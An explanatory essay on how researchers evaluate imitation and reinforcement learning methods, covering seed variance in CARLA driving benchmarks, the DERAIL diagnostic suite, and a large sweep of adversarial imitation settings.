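CARLA is an open-source simulator of towns with cars, pedestrians and changeable weather. At each step, the policy receives a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left at the next intersection", and it returns steering, throttle and brake. The version used in 2019 had two towns, with 2.9 km and 1.4 km of road.

CARLA's original benchmark counted an episode as a success if the car reached its destination, whatever it hit on the way. Codevilla and colleagues proposed a stricter benchmark, NoCrash, in which an episode ends in failure if a collision exceeds a fixed force or time runs out, but not if the car runs a red light. The car drives the same 25 routes in empty, regular and dense traffic, with 0, 65 and 220 other road users respectively, according to the slides for *Learning Situational Driving* (Ohn-Bar, Prakash and colleagues,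 2020). The easiest condition uses the town and the four kinds of weather from the training data, and the hardest uses the other town and two new kinds of weather.

The demonstrator was a program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian. Codevilla and colleagues recorded more than 400 hours of its driving, which took over 200 GPU-days, and kept 100 hours after filtering. They trained most models on 10 of those hours. Their network usually started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the training conditions, the network succeeded in 97% of episodes in empty streets, 83% in regular traffic and 42% in dense traffic. In the new town and weather, the figures were 90%, 56% and 24%.

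### What the twelve runs measured

Codevilla and colleagues reported these figures under the heading "variance":

| Task | Random initial weights | ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 23% | 4% |
| Regular | 26% | 12% |
| Dense | 42% | 38% |

They define the variance in an equation:

Var(π) = E_D[Var_I(π | D)] + Var_D(E_I[π | D])

Here π stands for the policy's score on the benchmark, D for the training data and I for the random initialisation. The first term is the variance between runs on the same data, averaged over possible datasets. The second is how much the average score varies from one dataset to another. Twelve runs on one dataset can only estimate the variance between runs on that dataset. By this definition the figures are variances, in squared units, but Codevilla and colleagues describe them as changes of "up to 42%" in the success rate.

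The figures could be the gap between the best and worst run, as the wording suggests. Twelve draws from a bell curve typically span about 3.3 standard deviations, so a gap of 42 points would imply a standard deviation of about 13 points. The figures could also be variances in squared percentage points, in which case the standard deviation is the square root of 42, or 6.5 points. They can't be variances of a success rate written as a fraction, because a number between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, which rules out 0.42.

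| Task and initial weights | Reported | Standard deviation if squared points | Standard deviation if best-to-worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, random | 23% | 4.8 | 7.1 |
| Regular, random | 26% | 5.1 | 8.0 |
| Dense, random | 42% | 6.5 | 12.9 |
| Empty, ImageNet | 4% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Regular, ImageNet | 12% | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Dense, ImageNet | 38% | 6.2 | 11.7 |

The two readings imply different effects of the seed, because each run's score also includes rollout noise. The training conditions have 100 episodes, from 25 routes in four kinds of weather. If episodes succeeded independently at the success rates above, rollout noise alone would have a variance of about 3, 14 and 24 squared points for the three traffic levels. The figures with ImageNet weights are 4, 12 and 38. If these are variances in squared points, most of the variation could come from rollout noise, and the seeds would add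 a standard deviation of only about 4 points in dense traffic. If they are best-to-worst gaps, that standard deviation would be more than 10 points. The comparison is rough, because Codevilla and colleagues don't state which town the twelve models drove in, and repeating the same routes produces less noise than independent episodes would.

Under either reading, pretraining made the results much steadier in empty streets but barely changed them in dense traffic. Pretraining fixes many of the initial weights, but the traffic and the order of the training examples still differ between runs.

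A comparison of two models gives better evidence that the seed changed the driving. Both started from ImageNet weights, trained on the same 10 hours of data, and were tested in dense traffic in the new town and weather. One pressed the throttle harder and hit other vehicles more often, apparently because it had learned a less general braking habit. The other completed more episodes but ran out of time more often, because it tended to stop even when there was no danger. Codevilla and colleagues could see these differences because they logged why each episode ended and how hard each model pressed the throttle.

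In their main comparison, on the original CARLA benchmark, they reported the best of five seeds instead of the average. The best of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so if the standard deviation across seeds were 5 points, picking the best would add about 6 points to the score. With moving traffic, their model led the best earlier method by 9 points in the training conditions and by 26 in the new town and weather. Unless the earlier methods had the same advantage, choosing the best seed could explain much of the 9-point lead, but not the 26-point lead.

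### How nearly equal errors become different driving

In driving, as with Cowling's robot arm, prediction error is a weak guide to performance. For *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 models to steer in CARLA while the expert program controlled the speed. Among the half with the lowest steering error, the correlation between that error and the success rate was only 0.39 in absolute value. Two models had similar errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The model that crashed made a large, brief steering mistake in a turn, which hardly affected its average error. The two models also differed in their loss function and number of cameras, so this wasn't a comparison of seeds alone.

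Two seeds can produce such a pair because many settings of a network's weights fit the recordings about equally well. Each setting makes its small errors in different places, and those errors then pass through several stages:

1. **The car's position.** At the demonstrator's usual 35 km/h, a car pointing one degree off its lane drifts 17 cm sideways every second. That changes the camera's view and so the next action. A policy that steers back keeps the error small. If it instead treats the new view as normal, the drift continues.
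2. **The traffic.** A car that brakes a little early reaches the next junction a second later and meets different vehicles there. Those vehicles may also have to react to it. After a few junctions, two nearly identical policies can be in quite different situations.
3. **The pass mark.** Missing a parked car by 10 cm counts as a success, and hitting it ends the episode as a failure. A small difference in position can therefore decide the result of the whole episode.

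Stopping can have the same effect as a crash. A cloned policy can learn to stay stopped, like the car in Spencer and colleagues' example that kept braking, so a slightly weaker response to a green light may use up the rest of the episode. This became worse with more data. When Codevilla and colleagues trained on 100 hours instead of 10, timeouts in the empty new town with new weather rose from 4% of episodes to 42%.

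Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, isolated the part of this process that doesn't depend on traffic. They used behavior cloning on the MuJoCo walkers and made the task as easy as they could, with 1,000 full demonstrations, a deterministic demonstrator and simulator, and the same type of network for the learner and the demonstrator. The error on held-out data fell smoothly, but on Walker2d the score swung widely, even between consecutive training updates. When they moved the weights of one good policy in small steps along two directions, the error also changed smoothly while the score jumped up and down.

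Each training update uses a small random batch of examples, so its direction is partly noise. Block and colleagues found that feedback between the policy and the body amplifies this noise. They prove that in some systems the lost reward can grow exponentially with episode length even while the prediction error stays small. Because the growth compounds, a deviation that grows by 0.1% per step is 2.7 times as large after 1,000 steps, and one that grows by 1% per step is about 21,000 times as large.

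They explain the sudden failures with a "cliff" in the reward. Suppose a policy has a single parameter, and its training loss is half the squared distance from the ideal value. The reward is good within a distance of 0.05 and terrible beyond it, as when a walker loses its balance. With a learning rate of 0.01 and gradient noise of variance 1, the parameter keeps wandering around the ideal value with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Roughly 48% of checkpoints then lie beyond the cliff, even though the wandering adds only 0.0025 to the average loss. A slow running average of the parameter, which gives each new value a weight of 0.0001, has a standard deviation of about 0.007 and almost never crosses the cliff.

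Averaging the network's weights this way reduced the swings in every setup that Block and colleagues tried, and it never lowered the score. Larger batches and a falling learning rate also helped, which fits Kripner and Straka's finding that lowering the learning rate to zero gave a better policy than the neighbouring checkpoints. More data didn't remove the swings, even when every update used fresh demonstrations, and neither did regularisation or changes to the network's architecture.

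*On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation* (Klingner, Müller and colleagues, 2022) found swings in CARLA similar to those between checkpoints in the walker experiments. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic offences. On ten long routes in an unfamiliar town, one model's score ranged from 5 to 35 out of 100 during training. Repeated tests of a fixed checkpoint had standard deviations of only 2.6 to 4.8 points, so test noise is unlikely to explain the whole range. Two runs that differed only in the seed ended with scores of 26.3 and 17.5, but each was tested only once, so the effect of the seed can't be separated from that of the simulator.

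Unlike CARLA, NAVSIM tests driving without feedback. It scores the paths that a model plans for recorded scenes, so one mistake doesn't change the next camera image, and the same model always gets the same score. *CLOVER* (2026) reports NAVSIM scores that differed by less than 0.02 points across three training seeds. The lack of feedback may not be the only reason for such close agreement, because NAVSIM also averages over thousands of scenes.

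### The same problem in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers had already found that random seeds could change their conclusions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) trained one algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test of the difference between them gave p = 0.0016.

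That p-value probably overstates the evidence. Both groups came from the same algorithm, so a valid test should find a difference at the 5% level in only about one split in twenty. Henderson and colleagues compared results across all of training, where each score depends on the ones before it, which can make a chance difference look more certain than it is. Their example shows that an average of five runs can mislead, but not how often, because it is a single split. In the earlier work they reviewed, most results came from three to five runs, and one paper reported only its best two or three.

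In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured how often results from only a few training runs are misleading. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, with two to three hours of play per game, then repeatedly drew smaller sets from those runs. The median score across games, the usual summary, needed about 50 to 100 runs to become reliable, but most papers had used three or five. One algorithm that had looked worse than another in the published scores was probably better.

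Few groups have the computing power for that many runs. Agarwal and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 1,000 GPU-days for five runs on the full set of over 50 Atari games. They recommend reporting confidence intervals and replacing the median with the average of the middle half of all scores, which varies less between sets of runs. With only three runs, however, their intervals were still too narrow.

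A reinforcement learning agent collects its own data, so an early difference between seeds also changes the data it later learns from. Cloning doesn't have this source of variation, which makes the differences Codevilla and colleagues found between their models more surprising. The figure of 50 to 100 runs doesn't necessarily apply to a cloned driver, because it depends on the algorithms, the games and the summary statistic.

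The effect of the seed is easier to isolate in a repeatable simulator. *GzDRL* (2026) describes a deterministic simulator in which the learning curves of five reinforcement learning runs coincided when the runs shared a seed, while those of five runs with different seeds scattered widely. The effect is harder to isolate in CARLA. In their post on *release 0.8.2* (2018), CARLA's developers called its experiments reproducible but not entirely deterministic, and described how one crash made the car wait, which changed the rest of the run. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) reports that outcomes vary even when the traffic seed is fixed.

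### How many seeds driving papers report now

Several recent CARLA papers train each method three times. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) did this for the cloned driver that set the best published scores on the main public CARLA benchmarks, and tested each trained model once. The standard deviations depend heavily on the benchmark. An earlier version of the driver scored 22.5 ± 4.4 on Longest6 v2, which has 36 routes of about 2 km, and 83.6 ± 0.3 on Bench2Drive, which has 220 routes of about 150 m. Small differences have more time to grow on long routes, and averaging over 36 routes removes less noise than averaging over 220.

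With the reported spread, readers can judge some of their changes but not others. Training on demonstrations that relied less on information hidden from the learner raised the Longest6 score from 22.5 to 34.1, a gain of about four standard errors of the difference. Giving the policy three route points (the previous, current and next ones) instead of only the current one raised the score from 40.7 to 42.1, a gain of less than one standard error. The same change raised the Bench2Drive score by 2.0 points, more than five standard errors. With only three runs, though, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half to about six times the estimate.

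Retesting the same trained model can also change its score by as much as training a new one. According to LEAD's *FAQ*, repeated tests of the same checkpoint typically differ by 1 to 2 points on Bench2Drive and 5 to 7 on Longest6 v2. Nguyen and colleagues note that only about 2 points separated the best and fifth-best published methods on Bench2Drive before theirs. Rerunning the tests could easily change the order of those five. The method from Nguyen and colleagues leads by 8 points, which is well beyond this noise.

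*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) trained three models per method and tested each nine times. The repeated tests reduce only the simulator's noise. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) computes its intervals from the scores of separately trained models instead of treating every episode as independent. *MOVER* (2026) lists each seed's score. Two runs of its comparison model completed 172 and 167 of 220 routes.

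Single runs remain common outside CARLA. *MOVER* reports three runs for its CARLA results but only one per setting for nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives, where it warns against interpreting small differences. *VLG-Drive* (2026) uses one run per entry in its main NAVSIM tables, and an appendix adds two more for the central comparison. On the harder of its two tests, the proposed method led the closest alternative by 3.4 points in the first runs but by only 2.0 points averaged over all three.

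These papers are too few to establish what the whole field does, but they suggest that reporting has improved more than the number of runs, since three runs is no more than Henderson and colleagues found in 2017. Much of the reason is how long each run takes. Klingner and colleagues needed about 50 hours to train a model on their medium-sized dataset and about 5 hours to validate each checkpoint. Validating ten checkpoints takes another 50 hours, so training one method twelve times would take about 1,200 hours, before any final test.

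More runs would make the driving score more precise but wouldn't show what a car does wrong. *Beyond Infraction Scores* tests driving agents on narrower tasks, including a gauntlet of obstacles set at twelve widths, and measures whether the car correctly stops or drives on. One agent had the fourth-highest driving score but the lowest accuracy at this decision, 26%. The narrower test could also be more repeatable, because the expert driver switched between stopping and continuing at the same width for all three traffic seeds.

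## The DERAIL suite: small tasks that isolate one fault each

The obstacle gauntlet in CARLA tests one decision at a time but still needs the whole driving simulator. DERAIL, a suite by Freire and colleagues, doesn't need a simulator. Its nine artificial tasks are set in worlds as small as three or four states, a grid or a short list of numbers.

DERAIL proposes three rules for designing diagnostic tasks. Isolation means that each task tests one ability or one known flaw, so a failure shows what needs fixing. Parsimony means that each task is as simple as possible, so that many kinds of algorithm can run on it and researchers can repeat training often enough to average out the noise. Coverage means that the whole suite tests a wide enough range of abilities that an algorithm passing every task will probably do well on general tasks too. Researchers can check isolation and parsimony by looking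 at a task, but they can't check coverage that way because it depends on how algorithms perform outside the suite.

### What each task catches

**RiskyPath** has four states. From the start, the agent can take a safe route through a middle state to the goal, or a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to a disaster state the other half. Each step at the goal earns 1 point, and each step in the disaster state loses 100. In an episode that covers five states including the start, the safe route earns 3 points, while the shortcut either earns 4 or loses 400, for an average of −198.

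The task exposes a flaw in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an early reward-learning method. This method assumes that the demonstrator follows a path τ with probability

p(τ) ∝ exp R(τ)

where R(τ) is the path's total reward. With the true rewards, the formula makes the lucky shortcut about 2.7 times as likely as the safe route (e to the power 4 − 3) and the unlucky one practically impossible. That would make sense only if the demonstrator could choose how the shortcut turned out. An algorithm that relies on the formula may therefore infer a reward that favours the risky action. A later version, maximum causal entropy, models each decision using only what the demonstrator could have known at the time, so it should pass.

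**EarlyTerm** tests for termination bias. The agent can move back and forth between two states for ten steps or enter a third state, which ends the episode. In EarlyTerm+, every state gives a reward of 1, so the agent should avoid the third state. In EarlyTerm−, every state gives a reward of −1, so the agent should end the episode as soon as it can. An algorithm whose learned reward is always positive will pass EarlyTerm+ and fail EarlyTerm−, and one whose learned reward is always negative will do the opposite. The MuJoCo walkers that can fall resemble EarlyTerm+ alone, which is why testing on them didn't reveal the bias.

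**Branching** tests exploration. The agent makes ten choices in a row between two options. Any wrong choice leads to a dead end, so only one path earns a reward, and an agent choosing at random finds it on average once in 1,024 episodes. Algorithms that learn from demonstrations can copy this path, but an algorithm that learns by comparing its own attempts has to find it first.

**NoisyObs** puts the agent in a corner of a five-by-five grid and rewards it for staying at the centre. Each observation contains the agent's two coordinates followed by 20 random numbers. An algorithm does badly if it fits its policy or its reward to the random numbers.

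**InitShift** starts the learner somewhere the demonstrator never went. The world is a tree with two left-or-right choices. The demonstrator starts at the top and goes right twice, reaching a leaf worth 2 points. The learner starts one level down on the left, where going left earns 1 point and going right loses 1. Because the recordings contain only right turns, an algorithm that learns to value actions will turn right and do worse than chance. An algorithm that learns to value only states has no information about either leaf, so it does no better than chance. Comparing two of the learner's own attempts would be enough to identify the better turn.

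The other four tasks are following a parabola with continuous movements (Parabola), deciding which half of a list of 50 numbers has the larger sum (LargestSum), walking to a goal in a large grid (ProcGoal) and sorting four numbers by swapping them (Sort).

### What fifteen seeds showed

Freire and colleagues ran each algorithm with 15 seeds for 500,000 steps. They used publicly available implementations, left most hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) at their defaults, and did no tuning. Demonstrations were plentiful, with as many recorded steps as training steps. On tasks with discrete states they calculated each policy's expected score exactly, which removes rollout noise, and on the others they averaged scores over 1,000 episodes. They then scaled scores so that a random policy gets 0 and an optimal one gets 1.

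Several predictions came true. Maximum entropy failed RiskyPath and maximum causal entropy passed it. Only the algorithm that learns from comparisons solved InitShift.

The clearest result came from three implementations of GAIL. The versions in the imitation library and in Stable Baselines, a popular reinforcement-learning library, matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The version Justin Fu released with the AIRL code did the reverse. Two groups testing GAIL on a task with variable episode lengths could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they used different implementations.

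Other gaps between implementations are harder to interpret because each implementation had its own defaults. The Stable Baselines version of GAIL scored well below the other two on NoisyObs, Parabola, LargestSum and ProcGoal. On Parabola, the imitation library's AIRL scored close to the expert, while Fu's did worse than random. *imitation* (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022), the library's paper, notes that Fu's code and Stable Baselines could train the agent with only one reinforcement-learning algorithm, whereas imitation supported seven. A low score on NoisyObs could come from that algorithm, an unsuitable learning rate or a bug, and tuning might raise it.

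This objection applies much less to the termination result, because a badly tuned method should do poorly on both versions of EarlyTerm rather than match the expert on one and lose to a random policy on the other.

Behavioural cloning scored either near the expert or near random, with little difference between seeds. It did well on NoisyObs, LargestSum and ProcGoal and failed on Parabola and Sort. Freire and colleagues suspect that cloning handles unfamiliar states less well than reward learning, which favours goal-directed behaviour.

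This explanation is doubtful for Parabola. At each step, the agent moves sideways by 0.05 and chooses how far to move up or down. It never needs to move up or down by more than 0.15 to stay on the curve. Over 20 steps, a policy that never moved up or down would lose about 4 points on average. Gym, the toolkit whose format these tasks follow, draws random actions from a standard bell curve when their range is unlimited, and a policy that did the same would lose about 214. If that was the random baseline, never moving up or down would score 0.98. The clone learned from 500,000 steps of tiny movements, so if it scored near zero, it almost certainly made larger moves than any in its demonstrations. A fault in the implementation or its settings, such as leftover randomness in the actions, seems more likely than a general weakness of cloning.

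Even on these small tasks, the algorithm that learns from comparisons reached expert level with some seeds and was little better than random with others. On EarlyTerm, it compared clips of equal length. Every state there is worth the same, so every comparison was a tie and the reward network kept its random initial values, which sometimes happened to produce the right behaviour. A single successful run wouldn't have shown that the algorithm had learned the task. If each seed is equally likely to score 1 or 0, the standard error of the average is 0.13 with 15 seeds and 0.29 with three.

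### The case study: a policy that limits its own feedback

The unstable algorithm was deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, which Christiano and colleagues published in 2017. The current policy produces short clips of behaviour, and a judge picks the better clip in each pair. A reward network learns to predict these choices, the policy trains on the predicted reward, and the cycle repeats. In DERAIL a program made the choices using the true reward. The network's predicted probability that the judge prefers clip A to clip B is

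P(A preferred) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

where R_A and R_B are the total rewards that the network currently assigns to the clips.

The judge sees only what the policy does, and the policy does what the network currently rates highly. Suppose that halfway through training the policy reaches an excellent state that has never appeared in a clip. The network has learned to predict 0.6 for a decent, familiar state, but its prediction for the new one is arbitrary, say 0.2. Training then steers the policy back to the decent state. Because the excellent state doesn't appear in clips, the judge never has a chance to prefer it, and the prediction of 0.2 is never corrected.

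Branching is an extreme case, because a policy that chose at random for all 500,000 steps would reach the goal in only about 49 of its 50,000 episodes. It would earn nothing in the others, so comparing any two of those gives the network no information about the goal. Meanwhile, the policy is already adapting to the network's arbitrary early predictions, which can make the goal even harder to find.

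An experiment on NoisyObs supported the same conclusion. Freire and colleagues varied the number of random inputs from 5 to 500 on a seven-by-seven grid, with 24 seeds and 3 million steps per run. More noise lowered both the best score and the spread between seeds, and the average was higher with 50 random inputs than with 5 or 500. They suggest that some randomness stabilises training by keeping the policy's behaviour varied, but also makes the true reward harder to recover.

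They tried three ways of keeping the clips more varied:

- Lowering the policy's learning rate makes it settle on one behaviour more slowly. This raised scores on NoisyObs but helped only modestly on Branching.
- Taking a random action 10% of the time while collecting clips raised scores on NoisyObs, Branching and LargestSum. On every task this version did about as well as the original or better.
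- Adding a bonus for behaviour that is rare in the judged clips improved the same three tasks. But it did poorly on Parabola and ProcGoal, probably because they have so many possible states that the agent kept exploring for too long.

Random actions help on Branching mainly when the policy is nearly right. Half of them match the policy's own choice, so about 5% of choices change. If a policy always gets nine choices right and one wrong, random actions let it reach the goal about once in 32 episodes instead of never. If it gets three wrong, it reaches the goal about once in 11,000 episodes, less often than if it chose at random throughout.

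A suite needs more than one kind of task. If this one had contained only Branching, the novelty bonus would have looked like a clear improvement. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a similar mistake on a larger scale. Researchers who focused on hard-to-explore Atari games missed that, across the whole set of games, agents that took occasional random actions did better than agents rewarded for novelty.

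The case study supports its explanation only indirectly, because it compares the policies' scores and not how varied the clips were. Freire and colleagues also tested the changes only on DERAIL, including the two tasks that had suggested the problem. They showed that the suite makes it quick to try ideas, but not that the best idea would also help a simulated robot.

### How far the unit-test analogy goes

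Before DERAIL, *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) recommended its own small experiments as a diagnostic "unit-test" for developing large systems. It summarizes each agent's results as scores on seven core capabilities.

An important limit of the analogy is that a DERAIL task runs the complete algorithm, with its reward network, policy network and training loop, in a very small world, rather than checking one piece of code. A failure therefore narrows down which demand the algorithm can't meet, but not which component is at fault. The Parabola result, for example, could look like a weakness of cloning when the settings may have caused it.

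Finding the faulty component takes further experiments, which small tasks make practical. Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues (2019) give an example in *MDP Playground*, a set of adjustable toy tasks for reinforcement learning. Rainbow, an agent that adds several improvements to an older agent called DQN, was learning nothing, while DQN was learning. They switched off the additions one at a time on a toy task, and Rainbow did well only without the component that adds noise to the network's weights. The software library's version of that component was broken. According to their appendix, they had first noticed the failure on Atari games, a more realistic test, and then used the toy task to find the bug.

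One complete DQN run on a toy task took Rajan and colleagues about 35 seconds on a single laptop core, while one on Atari took four CPU-days, nearly 10,000 times as long. On the toy task, they could run five settings with ten seeds each in half an hour. Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020), in *Revisiting Rainbow*, argue that small environments let people without large computing budgets do research, and can still produce valuable scientific insights.

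Small tasks can also contain mistakes, and *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* warns researchers not to assume that a published environment is correct. DERAIL's appendix lists transitions for RiskyPath in which the shortcut leads to the goal or the middle state, but never to the disaster state. This is apparently a misprint, since the main text clearly describes the disaster. But anyone who programmed the task from the appendix would make the shortcut the best choice, and an algorithm with the flaw the task is meant to detect would pass. A reader can find such an error by hand in a four-state task, which is hardly possible in a physics simulator.

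Freire and colleagues accept that their tasks are less realistic than end-to-end tests and present them as a complement to realistic benchmarks. This answers the objection that solving a three-state task has no practical use. But with the coverage rule they make a stronger claim, that passing the whole suite should give confidence about general tasks, and they ran no experiments to test it.

### What researchers adopted

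The group released the tasks in seals, an open-source package that also contains "renovated" versions of standard benchmarks. In the renovated walkers, a fall no longer ends the episode, and the observation always includes the robot's position, so it contains everything needed to calculate the reward.

These changes go further than Kostrikov and colleagues' absorbing state. According to the documentation for the imitation library, the rule for ending an episode reveals part of the goal. In CartPole, for example, the agent balances a pole and the episode ends when the pole falls, so an algorithm can solve the task by learning only whether the reward is positive or negative. The absorbing state lets all algorithms use this information equally but does not remove it. By default, the library therefore raises an error if someone tries to train GAIL, AIRL or the preference method on episodes of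 varying length. Users can override the check, for instance when the ending rule is trivial and the task is hard.

Gleave and colleagues benchmarked the library in 2022 on five renovated MuJoCo tasks and none of the DERAIL tasks. The table converts their average scores over five seeds to percentages, with 0 for a random policy and 100 for the expert.

| Task | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
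| Ant | 84 | 90 | 9 |
| HalfCheetah | 99 | 88 | 99 |
| Hopper | 86 | 101 | 102 |
| Swimmer | 95 | 99 | 93 |
| Walker2d | 94 | 99 | 28 |

GAIL reached at least 88% on every task even though falling no longer ended the episode, so its high scores on the ordinary walkers may not have depended on termination bias. The bias did, however, distort comparisons with other rewards.

The AIRL column fits the coverage rule poorly. In DERAIL, the same library's AIRL had scored high on most tasks and varied less between seeds than most algorithms. On Ant, it was barely better than random. The comparison isn't exact, because the group had since moved the library to a different software framework. Gleave and colleagues also note that AIRL's original paper reported good results on a custom version of Ant and didn't test Walker2d. Still, a researcher who had used the small tasks to predict AIRL's performance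 on these two robots would have been wrong.

The imitation library now has an option similar to the most successful change in the case study, though the case study may not have inspired it. When the preference method collects clips, the option makes a chosen fraction of the trajectories partly random. It is off by default, but the worked example in the library's *Preference Comparisons* sets the fraction to 5%.

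Few people outside the group seem to have used seals. By June 2025, its GitHub repository had 46 stars, according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, and the code had last been changed in September 2023. Stars are a weak measure of use, but they give no sign that small diagnostic tasks had become routine in imitation research.

### Do small tasks predict large ones?

Rajan and colleagues tested a related prediction in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent is given its reward. They made toy tasks harder step by step, for example by delaying the reward or adding noise, and made the same changes to Atari games and MuJoCo robots. They then checked whether an agent's scores ranked the settings in the same order on the toy tasks as on the games and robots. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical, was at least 0.7 in 19 of 24 experiments, positive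 but lower in four, and zero in one.

Chance is unlikely to explain this. If each experiment had five settings, as the toy experiment with delayed rewards did, random orderings would give a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time, or in about three of the 24 experiments. Some of the results were also useful in practice. On the toy task, the agent performed best when it held each action for an intermediate length of time. The same was true on the complex tasks, where adjusting this length sometimes doubled the score.

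But these experiments followed one agent at a time as conditions changed. A researcher choosing between two imitation algorithms needs to know whether the one that does better on small tasks will also do better on large ones, and they can't learn that from seeing an agent get worse with noise in both settings. Rajan and colleagues themselves say that toy tasks support only high-level conclusions, are probably worse for distinguishing similar agents, and can't supply hyperparameters for complex tasks.

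A direct test would check how well many algorithms' scores on the small tasks predict their scores on the large ones. *PACE* (2026) does this for language models acting as agents. It uses models with known scores to select the 100 cheap test items that best predict the results of an expensive agent benchmark, and it reports close agreement at under a hundredth of the cost. However, an item can predict a score well without showing why a model fails, so a suite chosen for prediction might look quite different from DERAIL, whose strength is diagnosis.

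Realistic benchmarks don't automatically predict performance elsewhere either. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) argues that, even after years of work on Atari, the field lacks a robust understanding of how to transfer techniques from one set of environments to another. The lack of realism in small tasks is therefore not a decisive argument against them.

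Some benchmarks aim for a middle ground. *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a policy still does what the demonstrator intended when conditions change, and measures robustness to each kind of change separately. Like InitShift, it addresses the problem that testing in the demonstrator's own environment rewards exact copying. Two of the four people who wrote it, Toyer and Russell, also worked on DERAIL.

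### Checking in layers

Small tasks are most useful as one of several checks, because a robot policy can fail for reasons unrelated to learning. The simulator might supply camera images under a different name from the one the policy uses, or the policy might output seven numbers when the robot needs eight. DERAIL can't detect such faults because it doesn't use the robot software.

*Nautilus* (Jin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for such faults before any long run. An AI coding agent writes the software that connects a policy to a simulator. The system compares the inputs and outputs that each side declares, then runs a short test to see whether they can exchange data. To check a simulator's connection more thoroughly, the system runs several published policies in that simulator and compares their success rates with the published ones. In 15 of 16 policy-benchmark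 pairs, the two rates were within 2.2 percentage points of each other. The largest gap was 3.8 points, for a policy that succeeded in 42.6% of episodes instead of the published 46.4%.

Comparing scores catches faults that a short test misses. In one experiment, Jin and colleagues had the agent write the simulator's side of the connection instead of using one they had already checked. With either of two Claude models, the resulting software completed the evaluation every time, but it reproduced the expected success rate in only 88% of trials with the stronger model and 79% with the weaker one. In the remaining trials, a researcher would have seen a normal-looking score and might have blamed the policy.

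Even a perfect connection doesn't show that the learned reward is correct. Every GAIL implementation in DERAIL ran without errors, and only the pair of EarlyTerm tasks revealed that some of them trained the agent toward the wrong behavior. It would be sensible to check the connection first, then reproduce a known score, and then run small tasks that test for the method's likely flaws. Each step takes fewer resources than training a new policy on the full benchmark, and each rules out one explanation if that policy then fails.

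The realistic test can also record more than success or failure. In *The Imitator Game* (2026), runs on real robots failed because the gripper closed too early, lifted an object too little or didn't let go. A success rate partly hides these causes. *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026) divides a simulated parcel-handling task into stages such as grasping, lifting, turning, inserting and releasing, and logs the first stage that fails. A parcel counts as jammed if, for example, it presses against the slot with more than 2 newtons of force for at least 0.2 seconds.

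These logs show where a run went wrong but not the physical cause. A parcel might jam because the policy aimed badly or because a weak grasp let it slip earlier. To examine the grasp separately, the study lets each policy pick up the parcel, then replaces its later hand commands with a movement that is the same for every policy. Differences in how well the parcel stays in the hand then mostly reflect the grasp. The experiment therefore isolates one fault, much as a DERAIL task would, but inside the realistic simulator.

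## Half a million trained agents: the price of a clean comparison

Giving every policy the same later hand movements isolates one cause by holding other things fixed. Researchers can also vary everything else at random so that the other differences average out, but this takes far more training runs. Orsini and colleagues used this second method for adversarial imitation in the Google study that compared reward functions with and without the absorbing state. They varied more than 50 settings, including the reward function, and trained over 500,000 agents.

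They wrote one program that could reproduce most earlier versions of adversarial imitation, depending on its settings. Some settings select a component, such as which of four reinforcement-learning algorithms to use. Others are numbers, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves a network's weights.

### One score from thousands of configurations

The study had ten tasks, each with 11 demonstrations. Five of the tasks were the MuJoCo walkers, including Humanoid. In the other five, a simulated five-fingered hand turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. The door and hammer tasks each count twice, once with demonstrations from a trained agent and once with demonstrations from a person.

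The first sweep varied 57 settings across more than 120,000 agents. For each configuration, the program independently picked a random option for every setting from a list. Orsini and colleagues then removed the clearly bad options and trained more than 250,000 agents in a main sweep of 43 settings, which supplied most of their conclusions. They used the remaining agents in follow-up experiments.

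They evaluated each agent ten times during training, over 50 episodes each time, and averaged the results. An agent that learns quickly therefore scores higher than one that reaches the same level later. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the demonstrator gets 1.

Comparing three reward functions this way means summarising thousands of scores for each. The average is a poor summary because it includes settings that nobody would keep after seeing the results, and the maximum depends on a single lucky run. Orsini and colleagues used the 95th percentile, the score that only 5% of the runs with a given reward function exceed. A random configuration has a 95% chance of falling below it, so the chance that 13 random configurations all fall below it is

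0.95¹³ = 0.51

The best of 13 random configurations beats the 95th percentile about half the time, so the percentile estimates the performance a researcher can expect from a method after trying about 13 configurations and keeping the best.

With this measure, a lucky seed can look like good settings, because the team trained one agent per configuration and task. Suppose one option scores 0.8 in every run, while another scores 1.0 in 6% of runs and 0.2 in the rest, purely by luck. The second option has the higher 95th percentile, but it averages about 0.25, and a researcher who retrained its best configuration would probably get 0.2. When Orsini and colleagues compared discriminator regularisers, they guarded against this by retraining the best settings with 30 seeds.

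### Why changing one setting at a time misleads

Researchers usually measure what a component contributes by switching it off and keeping everything else fixed. This gives a general answer only if the component's effect doesn't depend on the other settings. In adversarial imitation it often does. For example, the effect of the discriminator's regulariser depends on the discriminator's learning rate.

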